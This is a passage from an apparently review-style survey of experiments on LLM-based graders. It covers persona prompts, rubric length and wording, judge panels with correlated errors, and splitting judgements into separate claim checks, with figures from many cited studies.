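In search evaluation, a grader rates how relevant a document is to a query, and the ratings are used to rank search engines. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) adds one sentence, "You are acting as" followed by a persona, before a standard relevance prompt. This isolates the effect of a role better than either *SLMJury* or Song's experiment, although one persona, an evidence checker, included criteria.

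The other roles were a professional search-quality rater, a person interested in the query, an expert in its subject and a person with no connection to it. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state tests, the person with no connection was a nightclub interior designer. Mohtadi and colleagues drew three of the roles from two collections of personas, which gave eight conditions with a persona and one without. Six models rated short summaries of documents for 54 mostly factual queries and 86 longer, more open ones.

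GPT-4o agreed less with human raters under every persona on both sets of queries, with weighted kappa falling by 0.04 to 0.12. LLaMA-3.1-8B also lost agreement in every case, by up to 0.16. GPT-4o-mini stayed within about 0.01 of its normal agreement, and the larger LLaMA and Qwen models had both small gains and small losses. The search-quality rater persona, which resembles the role in the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, lowered agreement in nine of the 12 combinations of model and query set.

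Subject expertise made little difference. On the factual queries, personas with skills unrelated to the query gave Qwen2.5-72B its largest gain in agreement, 0.039. Subject experts raised its agreement by 0.010 or 0.018, depending on the collection. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated personas caused a loss of 0.193, the largest in the experiment. If personas worked by supplying relevant knowledge, those with unrelated skills shouldn't have beaten subject experts on any model, though with 54 queries the smaller differences may be noise.

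The ranking of search engines was more stable than the ratings, at least for the larger models. With LLaMA-3.1-70B, all eight personas brought the ranking on the open queries slightly closer to the human one, raising Kendall's tau from 0.90 to between 0.92 and 0.96. But with LLaMA-3.1-8B on the factual queries, tau fell from 0.90 to between 0.63 and 0.85. For the larger models, Mohtadi and colleagues attribute most of the change to strictness and emphasis, which affect all search engines similarly.

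They use personas as a stress test and don't recommend them as a way to get better ratings. If a search engine's rank changes with the assessor's role, it deserves a closer look. This is one of the better uses of a persona, since the personas only have to vary the judge's perspective and none of them has to be right.

### Roles in peer review

*PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three models review 1,920 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Each model reviewed with no role and as a professor, a PhD student, an undergraduate and an industry expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of giving a score of 8 was 57.7% higher as a PhD student and 53.5% higher as a professor than with no role. GPT-4o's rate rose most as an industry expert, by 51.3%, while DeepSeek-V3's rose by at most 20.5% in any role.

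These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how often each model gave an 8 without a role. They also don't match any obvious idea of how professors and students review, since the two roles affected Claude almost equally. The roles probably moved scores in the wrong direction, because the models already scored rejected papers higher than human reviewers did.

Chen and colleagues also compared instructions about structure with instructions about style, looking at the text of the review rather than its score. The structured steps alone raised the measure of specificity from 15.0 to 47.4, while the stylistic instructions alone lowered it to 7.2. The structured steps also made suggestions easier to act on. But the measure of how well evidence supported the claims was highest with style alone, at 0.77, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary prompt and 0.50 for structure. Chen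 and colleagues judge structure the best overall, which is reasonable for a reviewer who wants detail. On these figures, though, the stylistic prompt is better for a reviewer who mainly wants to avoid unsupported criticism.

### Whether an expert role adds expertise

The usual argument for an expert persona is that a designer can't write down everything an expert knows. Telling a model "You are an experienced physician" might lead it to apply medical knowledge and standards that no checklist contains. Most tests of this idea have models answer questions rather than grade answers, but a grader without an answer key needs much the same knowledge as a model answering the question.

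Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, such as lawyer and mother, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions with four families of open models. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with using none. Picking the best role for each question after the fact would have raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods for picking it in advance often did no better than chance. This suggests that the roles mostly changed answers unpredictably.

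Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found somewhat more favourable results for expert personas in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A relevant expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Expert personas matched closely to each question produced a significant average gain.

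In the same experiment, giving the model a name or a favourite colour, which can't be relevant to a maths problem, sometimes reduced accuracy by almost 30 points. This should worry anyone who writes personas for graders, although the figure is for the worst of 12 names or six colours, and a typical irrelevant detail does less harm. Larger models were no more robust than small ones. An instruction to ignore irrelevant details improved robustness only in the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more.

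Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that the record is mixed because personas help with behaviour that models learn late in training, such as tone, format and refusal, but interfere with the recall of facts learned earlier. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, scores rose in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but fell in coding, maths and the humanities. A safety persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

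Some of the improvement in writing may reflect the judge model's preferences, since Hu and colleagues note that the personas encouraged the structured format it preferred. The effect on refusals doesn't carry over directly to graders. Zhang's safety-expert persona called slightly fewer replies harmful, although a more cautious model might be expected to call more of them harmful.

The loss of factual accuracy matters most when a grader has to know whether a claim is true. *SLMJury* would probably not detect such a loss, because its judges were given the correct answer. Qwen3-14B's steadiness there therefore does not guarantee that an expert persona would be harmless when a grader has no reference answer, for example when grading a medical answer.

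The case for personas is stronger when a grader has to write feedback. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without one of 38 expert roles, and another model scored the answers out of five. The best method of choosing a role raised expertise depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, and the overall average barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. Roles slightly improved answers when people wanted advice but made them worse when people wanted a concept explained. A persona might therefore suit a grader that advises an author on a manuscript better than one that explains to a pupil what went wrong.

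### Panels of judges with different roles

Another argument for personas is that a developer can cheaply imitate a panel of judges by giving one model several roles. People who assess essays or grant applications often work in panels, in the hope that members will notice different things and correct one another's mistakes.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this design in *ChatEval*. Two copies of a model, each with a different role, discussed which of two answers was better. On 80 questions, agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4. The gain disappeared when both copies of ChatGPT had the same role, and Chan and colleagues took this as evidence that diverse roles are essential. But the gains are only five more questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4, so they are weak evidence for a general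 rule.

Song and colleagues ran a larger test in which their strict and lenient judges scored each piece separately, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their own scores over four further rounds. The final score was the average of the two. The lenient judge lowered its scores more than the strict judge raised its own, so the final scores were lower than the midpoint of the two judges working alone. The average essay score was 2.90, about 0.25 below that midpoint, and the average summary score was about 0.12 below.

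The instructions may have contributed to this. In the essay debate, the strict judge was allowed to raise scores that were too harsh, while the lenient judge was told to lower scores that lacked evidence. The instructions for summaries were more balanced, and the pull was weaker there.

Unlike the strict role alone, the debate also lowered the rank correlation with human scores, from 0.504 to 0.424 on the essays and from 0.458 to 0.409 on the summaries, and recalibration can't repair that. Song and colleagues blame the opposing roles for most of the harm. The summary results fit this explanation, since a debate between two neutral judges had a correlation of 0.447. On the essays, though, the neutral debate already lowered the correlation to 0.451, so most of the loss there came from the debate format. When they assigned the two roles to different models, no pair they tried beat the best single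 judge.

None of this refutes Chan's design, in which the roles were meant to direct attention to different aspects of an answer. Giving judges opposite levels of severity is a poor substitute. Laddha and colleagues also found that debate lowered accuracy, but their judges had no personas and only had to compare an answer with a reference, which left them little to discuss.

Panels that simply vote face another limit, which is that their members tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

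k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

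The best single judge matched the panel on this task, with 71.8%, and clearly beat it on two others. But a developer without human labels can't know which judge is best, and the average panel member was right on only about 67.5% of items, so a vote is still useful in that case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, but it found a stronger dependence among the most accurate models.

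Both experiments varied the model, not the persona. Copies of one model share all their training, so their errors probably overlap at least as much as those of models from different companies. The results of Mohtadi and colleagues are consistent with this. Most of their larger models gave nearly the same ratings under every role, so a panel of roles would have few independent votes. LLaMA-3.1-8B's ratings did vary with the role, but they agreed less with human ratings under every role.

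## Experiments on the wording and detail of rubrics

Unlike a role, a rubric gives the grader criteria, and in most experiments having one brings the grader's judgments closer to human judgments. Adding detail to the rubric helps much less reliably.

### A long rubric, a short one and none

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score 12,100 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Each model scored every essay with the test's own 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, and with only the instruction "Rate the response on a scale of 0 to 5". All the prompts gave the model the same role, a rater on a high-stakes English exam.

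Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B all agreed significantly better with expert ratings with either rubric than with none. But the longer rubric's extra 300 words raised weighted kappa by less than 0.01 for Claude and Llama and made no significant difference for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the experts with each increase in detail, because it gave higher scores. Weighted kappa counts a uniform shift in scores as disagreement, so subtracting a constant from Gemini's scores might recover some of the lost agreement.

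The experiment may understate the value of detail. The expert ratings had only three levels, so Yoshida counted both 4 and 5 as "high". A long rubric that helped a model tell a 4 from a 5 would therefore not have improved the model's measured agreement with the experts. Still, the models reached a weighted kappa of only about 0.6, while two experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9, and a longer rubric did not close that gap.

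### One overall score or several

The benefit of detail may depend on how many scores the grader has to give. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. The short prompt gave only the scale and the names of any traits to score, such as grammar or cohesion. The long one added the full rubric. Both called the model an expert essay grader. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five:

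| Essay collection | Scores per essay | Weighted kappa, short | Weighted kappa, full | Bias, short | Bias, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| DREsS | 3 | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| ELLIPSE | 6 | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |

When the models gave one overall score, the full rubric improved agreement with the human scores for all five models. It removed most of Llama's harshness and brought the spread of its scores closer to that of the human scores. When the models gave several scores, the short prompt did better in seven of the ten combinations of model and collection. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of many traits interfere with one another. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in writers, rubrics and scales. A better test would use the same essays and describe one trait at a time.

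The form of a rubric may matter as much as its length. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had GPT-4o and four instructors score handwritten answers to a university physics problem. In the first round, the graders scored each whole answer from 0 to 3 on six skills. In the second, they used a checklist that gave points for particular steps in each part of the problem. Tang and colleagues measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters' scores for the same answer vary much less than scores for different answers. For answers in the middle of the range, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.89 among the instructors. With GPT-4o included, it rose from 0.30 to between 0.77 and 0.90, depending on the model's temperature setting.

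This is weaker evidence for checklists than it looks. Each round used a different set of ten answers, so the sample changed along with the rubric. Only three answers in the first round were in the middle group. Zhu's objection to marginal reliability applies here too, since intraclass correlation falls when answers are alike, and answers in the middle group are alike almost by definition. GPT-4o was also only one of the five raters in the combined figures.

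Tang and colleagues then added one worked example, an answer with full marks, to the checklist. The correlation for middling answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. GPT-4o gave an average of 3 to 6 points to one answer that the instructors had scored at 14.5 out of 20. The example may have done so much harm because a perfect answer doesn't show how to give partial credit.

### Separate criteria inside the model

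A model might not apply criteria separately even if the rubric lists them separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the internal activity of 25 small open models as they scored writing from a Taiwanese English test. The researchers had another model damage 26 strong responses, one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. For each criterion, they averaged the difference in a scorer's activity between the original and damaged versions to get a "direction". On the longer tasks, the directions were partly distinct, so the models did represent the criteria differently.

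Huang and colleagues then added these directions to a model's activity while it scored the damaged responses. If the model used the criteria independently, the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction does. On average, the matching direction raised the score only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, which is about 2% of the matching direction's effect.

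This looks like the halo effect. Human raters show it too, so the models may be reproducing how people grade, but the responses had no human scores for individual criteria to check this against. The models were also base models, without training to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters, so graders in actual use may separate criteria better.

### Examples, context and separate calls

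In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) edited the rubrics shown to models and compared the models' scores with those humans gave under the original rubrics. The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, graded school essays and how well AI responses followed instructions.

For the essays, the edited rubrics added three scored examples and any available context, and the model graded each criterion in a separate call. Compared with separate calls alone, the full set of changes significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria tested. On word choice in one set of essays, for example, Kendall's tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama mostly did not show the same gains. It improved significantly on two criteria, got significantly worse on three and showed no significant change on eight.

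Separate calls made the biggest difference in the instruction-following task, where the grader answered yes/no questions about each response. GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 with a separate call for each question, but only 0.167 when it answered them all in one call, because it then leaned heavily towards yes. The differences on essays were smaller, and GPT-4o sometimes did better with all the criteria in one call.

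GPT-4o's scores for individual criteria also matched its own overall scores more closely than the human criterion scores matched the human overall scores. With separate calls and the full overall rubric, tau was 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.59 to 0.68 for people. A halo effect would produce this pattern. However, GPT-4o gave both sets of its own scores, while the two sets of human scores came from different people.

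Huynh and colleagues conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement, but this is their least secure finding. They compared three essay questions whose rubrics happened to differ in complexity and did not test a simpler version of any of them. The question with the most complex rubric may just have been harder to grade.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on added detail. Its benchmark has 2,593 human-written criteria for grading AI-written reports on 101 research questions. The researchers measured agreement with human graders by macro F1. For the verdict "satisfied", F1 combines the share of a grader's "satisfied" verdicts that are correct with the share of truly satisfied criteria that the grader identifies. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

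Sharma and colleagues found that adding a few short examples in brackets to each criterion raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points out of 100. When they then had a language model rewrite the criteria with further qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points, for instance from 0.760 to 0.564 on reports from Google's research agent.

They suggest that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. A criterion that requires a cited study might come to require a recent, peer-reviewed study with a description of its method. A grader that followed the longer version faithfully would then fail reports that people had passed under the original. If so, the extra detail changed the standard, and the grader applied it correctly.

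### How many levels to describe

Rubrics can also be made more detailed by adding score levels. Sharma and colleagues found that macro F1 was 16 to 22 points lower when graders could call a criterion partially satisfied than when they had only two options. Some of this drop occurs simply because three categories allow more ways to disagree.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline. Qwen 2.5 72B graded short answers to science questions, with the reference answer and a rubric in the prompt. As the number of labels rose from two to five, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model often called partially correct answers correct and irrelevant ones partially correct.

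Deng and colleagues also had the model grade each answer ten times and passed the answer to a human unless enough of the runs agreed. Under their strictest rule, the model graded 85.6% of answers at 81.1% accuracy when the rubric had two labels, but only 54% at 64.1% accuracy when it had five. The five-label rubric therefore left far more answers for people to grade and still produced more errors.

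A rating scale with more points can help a grader distinguish between answers. Choi and colleagues found that going from three points to five usually raised marginal reliability when models rated dialogue, but going to seven gave no consistent further gain.

### Clarifying the clauses that judges dispute

If adding detail throughout a rubric doesn't reliably help, a designer might add it only where the rubric is unclear. Disagreement among a panel of judges could reveal those places without human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

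Han and Kim used three benchmarks with existing human ratings: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR Topical-Chat (replies in casual dialogue). Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into clauses, while HealthBench's 34 standard criteria served as its clauses. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material, and Han and Kim counted how often each pair of judges disagreed. They then selected the most disputed clauses, up to half of each rubric's clauses and no more than five.

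The editor then rewrote each of the 23 selected clauses once, using the items that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. It added examples to the new clause if all five judges had passed some items and all five had failed others. Because adding examples to any clause can raise agreement, Han and Kim included a control in which the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from the rest.

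The experiment took 129,770 requests. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses beforehand and decided to count a rise in Krippendorff's alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The human measure in the table is Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and rank correlation for USR, each calculated from the five judges' combined verdict.

| | Original rubric | Disputed clauses edited | Random clauses edited |
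|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, agreement among judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval, agreement with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, agreement among judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, agreement with physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR, agreement among judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR, agreement with annotators | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, editing the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (interval 0.046 to 0.092). Alpha was also 0.074 higher than in the control, so the choice of clauses mattered. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Tau changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), which is consistent with a small gain or a slightly larger loss.

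Neither of the other benchmarks showed a qualifying effect. On USR, alpha rose by 0.027, which was too small an increase to qualify. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, but the drop was not significant after correction for the nine planned tests. The five edited HealthBench clauses applied to only 15% of the items, so even a useful edit could hardly have changed the overall figures.

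Editing random clauses gave slightly better agreement with people than editing disputed ones on all three benchmarks. None of these differences was clearly above zero, so they are at most weak evidence that targeted editing does harm. Three of the judges were also from the same model family as the editor, which may have made the editor's wording easier for them to follow.

Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite the whole rubric once and told it not to add new requirements. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every benchmark, while Sharma and colleagues found large losses. The two studies used different models for the rewriting, but the contrast suggests that the losses come from adding content to a rubric rather than from having a model write it.

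### Why judges can agree more without being more correct

Suppose a rubric says that a summary should contain only important information, and judges disagree about whether a politician's quotation is important. An editor can make the judges agree by adding that quotations are unimportant. But the experts who scored the summaries may have valued quotations, and the judges' disagreement doesn't show which reading the experts had in mind.

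A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the true quality, an error that all the judges share and an error of the judge's own. If these are unrelated to one another and have variances Q, C and E, then

correlation between two judges = (Q + C) / (Q + C + E)

squared correlation between one judge and true quality = Q / (Q + C + E)

squared correlation between the average of k judges and true quality = Q / (Q + C + E/k).

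If Q = 50, C = 10 and E = 40, the correlation between two judges is 0.60, one judge's correlation with true quality is 0.71, and the five-judge average's correlation with true quality is 0.86. If an edit then makes the judges share a misreading that used to vary between them, so that C rises to 20 and E falls to 30, the correlation between judges rises to 0.70. A single judge is as accurate as before, but the five-judge average's correlation with true quality falls to 0.81, because averaging doesn't reduce shared errors.

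If the edit had instead made the clause match the experts' reading, E would have fallen without a rise in C, and every figure would have improved. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using a small set of human labels or the original annotators' instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

Graders can make errors even when the standard is clear. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked for more information, then marked the criterion as met. The negative phrasing seems to have caused the mismatch between the model's judgement and its output. A designer could avoid this by asking the grader whether the response requests more information and having a program reverse the answer.

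### Replacing words with synonyms

If a rubric fixes the standard, replacing its words with synonyms should not change the grades. Choi and colleagues combined their results for synonyms with those for typos and line breaks, so the effect of synonyms alone is unknown. Detailed instructions usually reduced the combined variation, for instance from 28% to 10% when GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded.

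In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to the wording. They gave five models the original version of each grading prompt and four paraphrases. One prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable", and a paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Agreement between the versions averaged 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts, compared with 0.89 when the models repeated an identical prompt.

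Grades were more consistent across paraphrases when the criteria were concrete. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence and 0.47 for whether it was correct, but only 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of replacing a word with a synonym, because the paraphrases changed whole prompts, including some descriptions of the grader's role and the output format. Kappa also treats a change in score from 7 to 8 as a complete disagreement, and it can be very low when nearly every reply gets the same verdict.

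*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, it compares an original rubric with a paraphrase and with a version that lists the criteria in reverse order. Results tended to shift more for methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than for a method that first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusted the distribution of scores.

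Deng and colleagues also tested synonyms, but in the students' answers rather than in the rubric. Synonyms reduced the grader's reliability more than typos, scanning errors or added words did. Some substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the lower marks for those answers may have been correct.

Stability under rewording isn't always a good sign. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of paraphrased instructions, measures stability separately from correctness, so by design a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a perfect score. A grader that ignored its rubric entirely would also do very well on such a test.

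Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for this problem by reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the responses the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for another. Some verdicts should have stayed the same, because a response that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it. But when the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of cases. A small model wrote the test material and some of it may have been faulty, but better rubric wording alone clearly would not have fixed this judge.

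### When a short rubric is enough

Longer rubrics cost more to run. In Yoshida's experiment, the average prompt for Claude, including the essay, was 665 tokens with the short rubric and 1,077 with the full one. The full rubric used 62% more input but raised kappa by less than 0.01. Writing a rubric can cost far more than running it, though. Han and Kim's evaluation requests cost about $237 in total, while the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues took more than 2,800 hours of human work.

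A short rubric is a sensible default for a familiar quality on a coarse scale, such as whether an essay is weak, average or strong, because most models have already learned roughly what this means. Detail is more valuable when it states a local rule that a model couldn't infer. For example, one of the essay rubrics that Huynh and colleagues used instructs raters to ignore writing conventions, while another for the same essays scores them. A grader couldn't work out which rubric applied from general knowledge of good writing. Nor could it work out how many points an examiner gives for each step of a physics problem from general knowledge of physics.

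Because models respond so differently to the same text, a designer should compare the short and long versions on some human-scored work before choosing. Smaller errors take more scored work to detect. In the study by Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale with either prompt, and five essays were enough to detect this. Detecting the full rubric's bias of −0.05 on overall essay scores took at least 515 essays.

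## Experiments on splitting one judgement into separate checks

A grader can read a long rubric and still give one holistic score. The alternative is to ask for a separate answer on each part of the rubric. Splitting the judgement this way can make graders much more consistent with one another, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is mixed.

### The arguments for and against splitting

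The main argument for splitting a judgement is that small questions leave less room for disagreement, because the designer has already decided what matters and the grader only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. Malaquias et al. (2026) argue this in *Prosa*, their benchmark of Portuguese chats, and add that only a strong judge can reliably combine many criteria into one number.

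Separate answers are also easier to inspect. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) point out in *SESSE* that a person or a second model can recheck one answer without redoing the whole judgement. If two judges disagree, the record shows which checks they answered differently.

In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, judges that scored answers on a few abstract dimensions had a rank correlation with one another of only 0.35. The correlation rose to 0.82 with a checklist that was written once for each question and then frozen. But the checklist also named facts that the answer should mention, so the gain may come from this added content and not from splitting the judgement. *OpenBioRQ* has not yet compared the scores with those of human experts.

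Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three model judges grade nine sets of human-labelled work, changing only whether the judges received the criteria one per call or all at once. The judges gave a verdict on every criterion in both cases, so the experiment tested separate calls, not separate verdicts. The paper's main conclusions were the same either way. One was that, on criteria with several levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, so separate calls didn't remove the errors that judges share.

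The argument against splitting a judgement is that separate checks can miss qualities that belong to the whole answer rather than to any one part. For example, a program can look right line by line and still not run. Lee and colleagues name this kind of problem as the main reason their method lost accuracy on coding and reasoning tasks. A survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), also warns that fine-grained checks can make omissions harder to detect.

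### Splitting the answer or the reference

The most careful test of the omission problem is by Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, a separate paper from the experiment on safety benchmarks. A judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang compared four ways of doing this in a single call:

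- Split the candidate answer into claims and check each one against the reference.
- Judge the candidate as a whole with a rubric that lists correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Split both.

The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. Each question had two candidate answers, one of which was a word-for-word copy of the reference. The other was a false answer on TruthfulQA and an incomplete one on ASQA and QAMPARI, where Zhang kept only the first half of the listed answers.

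One ASQA question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, construction started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch began only on 26 October 1928. The candidate gives only the 1923 date.

Splitting the candidate answer into claims gives only one, that construction started on 28 July 1923. The reference confirms it, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answer supported. Splitting the reference gives two claims, one about 1923 and one about the arch. The candidate covers only the first, and Opus judged the answer partially supported.

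If A is the set of claims in the answer and R the set of claims in the reference, the two designs measure different fractions:

share of the answer's claims that are in the reference = |A ∩ R| / |A|

share of the reference's claims that are in the answer = |A ∩ R| / |R|.

For the bridge, the first fraction is 1/1 and the second is 1/2. Deleting a claim from a fully correct answer reduces the top and bottom of the first fraction equally, so it stays at 1 however much is missing. The judge therefore can't find an omission by checking only the answer's own claims. It can still notice one because it has the reference, but nothing on its list prompts it to look.

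The table gives accuracy on ASQA in per cent, with the share of incomplete answers that the judge recognised as incomplete in brackets.

| Judge | Candidate split | Holistic rubric | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 (55.5) | 85.0 (70.0) | 97.5 (95.0) | 90.0 (80.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 (16.0) | 72.0 (46.5) | 93.3 (87.0) | 80.3 (61.0) |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 (12.5) | 69.8 (45.5) | 86.8 (74.5) | 75.5 (52.0) |
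| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 (43.0) | 81.0 (62.0) | not run | not run |

Splitting the candidate was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic rubric, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than the rubric, a modest increase for a gain of this size.

The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main candidate-splitting prompt didn't, but this difference is not the main cause of the gap between them. Zhang tested other wordings on 50 of the ASQA answers, including one that asked the candidate-splitting judge to consider completeness. Opus scored 78% with all three candidate-splitting prompts and 88–94% with the three holistic ones.

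Splitting both texts was less accurate than splitting only the reference, although the judge had the list of missing claims in both cases. Zhang doesn't explain why, but a long list of confirmed claims may make an answer look better than it is. Zhang scored only the judge's final verdict, so a program that read the list of missing claims might have done better.

On QAMPARI, the holistic rubric was already at least 99% accurate, so splitting the reference could add almost nothing, and splitting the candidate was 1.75 to 7 points less accurate. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate was slightly more accurate than the rubric for all four judges. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three points each, were significant. For example, one question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer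 is "the right". Opus rated the candidate answer unsupported when it split the candidate, but partially supported under the holistic rubric. Checking claims one at a time seems to help with contradictions, because the false claim gets its own entry.

Splitting the reference has its own weakness, which is that the judge can miss false statements added to an answer. The pupil's answer about ice, for example, gives the lower density and its cause, so it would cover a reference that contained only those two points, and the judge would have no check for the false remark about other liquids. Zhang's incomplete answers contained no such additions, so the ASQA results probably overstate how well this design works.

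### When an incomplete answer is good enough

The result on ASQA also depends on treating every omission as a fault. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them ASQA answers labelled incomplete that Zhang considered fully supported. For example, one question asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, and the candidate gives the correct date, 6 December 1865. Its constructed label is "incomplete" because the reference also says when the amendment was passed, though most people who asked that question would be satisfied with the ratification date.

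Changing those nine labels reverses the order of the designs. These are the numbers of correct verdicts out of 60:

| Judge | Labels | Candidate split | Holistic rubric | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Zhang's own | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhang's own | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
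| Gemini Flash Lite | Zhang's own | 55 | 53 | 52 |

Under Zhang's labels, the candidate split leads the rubric by only one or two answers, and one person assigned those labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. This is too little evidence to conclude that people in general would prefer the candidate split. But the result does show that the best design depends on whether "supported" means correct or complete, so a designer has to decide which it means before choosing what to split.

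A further test used answers written by models. The reference-splitting judges accepted only 19–36% of the full answers, because a fluent answer rarely covers everything in an ASQA reference. The labels were poor, since some of the full answers were probably incomplete and a quarter of the supposedly shortened ones had lost nothing. Still, an overseer that blocked every answer with a missing detail would block a lot of acceptable work.

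### One rubric against longer procedures

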